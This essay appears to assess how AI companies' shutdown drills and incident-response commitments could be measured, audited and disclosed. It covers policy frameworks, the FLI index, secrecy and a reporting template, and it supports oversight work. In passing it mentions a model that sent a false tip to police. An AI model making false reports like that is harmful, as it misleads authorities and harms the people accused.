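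Hiring an auditor is an activity rather than an outcome, and as Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline. The minimum standards could be the most useful part, depending on how the companies write them. A standard such as "The on-call team will halt at least nine of ten test runs within 30 minutes" would give the auditor an outcome to check, while "The company will maintain a shutdown capability" would only add another document.

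The table sorts each set of commitments by what a company would have to show.

| Text | What it calls for | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 (since replaced) | Exercises for incident scenarios | Activity |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Risk Reports and a yearly review of procedures | Document and activity |
| Anthropic's red-teaming goal | Finding at least as much as the bug bounty participants | Outcome |
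| OpenAI's framework | An incident plan, investigations and security tests | Document and activity |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Safety case reviews | Document |
| EU code of practice | Incident reports by a deadline, and signs of a healthy culture | Document, with some outcomes |
| SB 53 | A published framework and incident reports by a deadline | Document |
| White House Accord | A safety team, an auditor, a timetable, standards and a board meeting | Activity and document |

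None of these texts requires a company to show that an exercise made its response faster or stopped a fault from returning, so a company could comply with all of them without knowing whether its drills work.

### When an exercise produces a playbook

Governments also count documents as results. The US exercise at Microsoft's Virginia offices in June 2024 was the first of two that year. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held the second in September at the San Francisco offices of Scale AI, which supplies training data. In January 2025 the collaborative's parent agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on both exercises.

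The playbook is a guide to voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. It has checklists of what a company should tell the agency, and explains what the agency will do with the information and which legal protections apply. This is a better result than a report that only the participants see, because a company that did not attend can use the checklists and a new employee can find out whom to call.

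A playbook helps only if people use it when something goes wrong, and publishing it doesn't show that they do. CISA could check by comparing the AI incident reports it received from companies each year before and after January 2025, when the playbook came out. It could count the reports, see how many included the items on the playbook's checklist, and measure how soon companies shared an incident after discovering it. The number of reports would probably have risen anyway as AI attacks became more common, so how complete and prompt they were would be better evidence.

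Comparing companies that joined the exercises with those that did not would be less convincing, because firms that accept such invitations probably already share more information. A better test would be to send the playbook, with a short briefing, to six of twelve companies chosen at random, then give all twelve a mock incident without warning. The evaluator would record how long each company took to get the right details to someone at the agency who could act on them. The other six could find the playbook online, so the test would measure the benefit of the briefing and reminder, not of the playbook's existence.

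OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows why such a test is needed. Its officials took part in the June 2024 exercise on sharing information. Two years later, OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to an Australian agency's public tip-off address, at least 29 days after documenting it. This does not mean that the playbook failed, because it was written for American agencies and a different kind of incident. Still, people who have discussed a problem or have a document about it may handle it badly.

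Playbooks also go out of date. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, one of the laws that protected companies when they shared information, lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025. During that time, a company that followed the playbook could not rely on all the protections it described. An auditor who receives a plan as evidence should therefore ask when someone last revised it and why.

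### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Outsiders who don't have time to read every policy may turn to a published ranking. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies from A+ to F. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence on each company and graded it in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, and three companies failed.

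Several indicators are relevant to exercises, but none measures them directly. A new indicator assesses how companies handle harms that their systems have caused or allegedly caused. It is part of the current harms domain, in which Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Mistral an F. Another indicator covers serious incident reports and notices to governments. The indicator closest to a measure of safety culture covers reporting culture and companies' record with whistleblowers. It is part of the governance domain, in which Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

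Readers can learn little about incident response from these grades alone. The new indicator is one of nine in its domain, and the reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. If all domains counted equally, and all indicators within each domain did too, incident response would make up 1/54 of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on it would gain 0.07 points overall, compared with Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. The same improvement in reporting culture, one of four indicators in its domain, would add about 0.17. The actual weights may have been quite different. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

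A low grade on the index can also reflect poor disclosure rather than poor practice. The index draws on public material and a survey that only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. A company that drills its engineers every month but publishes nothing may get a lower grade than one that holds no drills but has a well-written policy. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company can raise its grade by cooperating with the institute. That is a reasonable way to reward openness, but it makes the grade harder to interpret as a measure of safety.

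The panel looked beyond policies where it could. It thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing the company. The institute also concluded that companies' stated commitments were an unreliable guide to what they did. That conclusion is probably right, and it applies to much of the evidence behind the index.

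The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches at OpenAI and before Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A board member who cited the summer grades in December would be relying on evidence that predates the most informative tests of either company's incident response. Comparing editions requires care too. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but the institute had added two indicators between editions, so part of the drop may come from the new indicators.

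The index is useful for finding companies that disclose almost nothing and for choosing what to ask the others. It can't show that one company's drills work better than another's.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything they learn from an exercise. A red team's report may explain how to get past a network filter that engineers will need months to rebuild. Publishing the report would help attackers, and possibly a model that could read it.

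Legal exposure might also lead a cautious company to write less down or not hold the drill. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies. If a debrief recorded that the stop control was unreliable and someone was later harmed, the record would be very useful to lawyers for that person's family.

Publicity can also make a debrief less honest. An engineer is unlikely to admit to having frozen for ten minutes if a regulator, a journalist or a future employer might read about it. Hospitals face the same problem, which the US Congress partly addressed in 2005 with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act. The act keeps certain analyses of errors out of most court cases if the hospital prepares them for an approved safety organization, but the patient's medical records stay available to the courts. AI companies could reasonably ask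 for a similar law, as long as the factual records of their exercises also stayed available.

Security and privacy justify withholding far less than companies usually withhold. Companies should keep engineers' names private, and revealing the location of an open weakness would help an attacker. But they could report how many drills they held last year and what share of teams met the time limit without helping attackers or identifying anyone. Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell whether that is the motive unless someone independent sees what the company left out.

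### Disclosure that protects secrets

Publishing only aggregate results would meet most of the objections. A company could report that its teams halted 17 of 24 test runs in time, and that nine of 12 severe findings had a repair that passed a retest. An attacker would learn that three severe weaknesses remained, but not what or where they were. If that still seemed risky, the company could wait six months to publish the figures, by which time it should have fixed most of the weaknesses. California will take a similar approach to real incidents. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines companies' incident reports and removes identifying details.

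A company can easily make aggregate figures look good, so someone has to check them against the raw records. The accounting profession's SOC 2 reports are a model for this. Many technology companies, including OpenAI, pay auditors for a SOC 2 report on their security controls and typically show it to customers under a confidentiality agreement. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. A customer who wants evidence about shutdown drills should ask for the equivalent of a Type II report.

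The auditor would not need to retest every repair. If a company says that it has repaired 100 weaknesses but 20 of the repairs don't work, an auditor who retests 13 chosen at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only five don't work, the chance falls to 51 per cent. A small sample is therefore likely to expose widespread exaggeration but can easily miss occasional mistakes. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the company could otherwise offer its 13 best repairs.

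Anthropic's current policy sets terms for confidential review. The company may redact its Risk Reports to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep the public safe or preserve people's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly. In a full external review, the reviewer receives a version redacted only where the law requires it or where Anthropic needs to preserve its legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewing organizations must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

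These terms are strong, but Anthropic has to apply them only in limited circumstances. A full review is required when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a dramatic degree and also omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. The policy does not require a Risk Report to include drill results, although they would fit in its discussion of how effective the safeguards are.

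Outsiders can learn more about an exercise by being present. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside AI companies, and reported that Anthropic, which he heads, had begun working with some. An evaluator inside the company could watch an unannounced probe and see whether people hesitated, which a published summary would not show. METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October 2026, showed that outsiders with deep access can find faults the company missed. But evaluators who depend on a company for access may soften their criticism to keep it. A contract that guarantees access for a fixed term and lets the evaluator publish without the company's approval would reduce that risk.

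### A one-page reporting template

A company could report the effect of an exercise on one page. The example entries below are for a made-up company that ran the 12-team trial of a shutdown drill.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Procedure | On-call engineers pause a run unless they can clear the alarm within 30 minutes |
| Exercises held and cancelled | 6 half-day drills; 144 unannounced probes after them, plus 5 cancelled and rescheduled |
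| People covered | 36 of 72 on-call engineers assigned to the drill; 33 attended |
| Main outcome and pass mark, with the date set | Dangerous runs halted within 30 minutes; a lead of at least 10 percentage points over undrilled teams; set on January 5 |
| Result, counting unfinished attempts as failures | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Comparison | Teams on the waiting list, chosen by lot: 24 of 48 (50%). Difference: 25 points (95% interval about 3 to 47) |
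| Needless halts | 5 of 24 harmless runs, against 4 of 24 on the waiting list |
| Severe findings | 5 found; 3 repairs passed a retest; 2 still open after 90 days |
| Faults that returned | 1 of the 8 kinds repaired last year |
| Decisions changed | One release delayed by two weeks; original plan dated March 3 |
| Real incidents in the same period | 2 alarms; runs halted after 22 and 95 minutes |
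| Outside checks and omissions | Auditor read all logs and retested 13 repairs of its choice; details of open faults withheld |

A reader can learn much from this page that a statement about "regular exercises" would leave out. The drill probably helped, though how much is uncertain. Two severe faults are still open, and in one of the two real incidents the team took more than three times as long as the rule allows.

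OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a useful public document to check against the template, because OpenAI wrote it partly to explain to regulators how it handles incidents.

| What to report | Mark | What the framework contains |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Present | An incident response plan that covers detection, severity, notification and investigation |
| Exercises held and cancelled | Partly | Red-teaming and penetration tests of security controls, without numbers; no drill of the response plan |
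| People covered | Partly | Regular training for employees and contractors, without attendance figures |
| Main outcome and pass mark | Missing | No target for response times |
| Result | Missing | |
| Comparison | Missing | |
| Needless halts | Missing | |
| Severe findings | Partly | A commitment to address root causes; no count of repairs and no retests |
| Faults that returned | Missing | |
| Decisions changed | Missing | |
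| Real incidents | Partly | Reports to authorities where the law requires them; no response times |
| Outside checks and omissions | Partly | Outside audits of security controls, but not of incident response |

One of the 12 items is present, five are partly present and six are missing. OpenAI has not broken any rule by leaving them out, because a framework describes how a company intends to work and the laws this one was written for don't require results. OpenAI has also published some of the missing material elsewhere, including its time targets and the timelines of several real incidents. A fair assessment of any company should check all its publications before marking an item as missing.

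An auditor hired under the White House Accord could fill in much of the rest from records OpenAI probably already has. The paging and job-control logs would give response times for real alarms. The list of corrective actions would show which severe faults were open and for how long, and the plan's revision history would show whether anyone changed it after the incidents of 2026. If OpenAI has never rehearsed the plan, the auditor could ask to watch an unannounced probe and would have a first result the same day.
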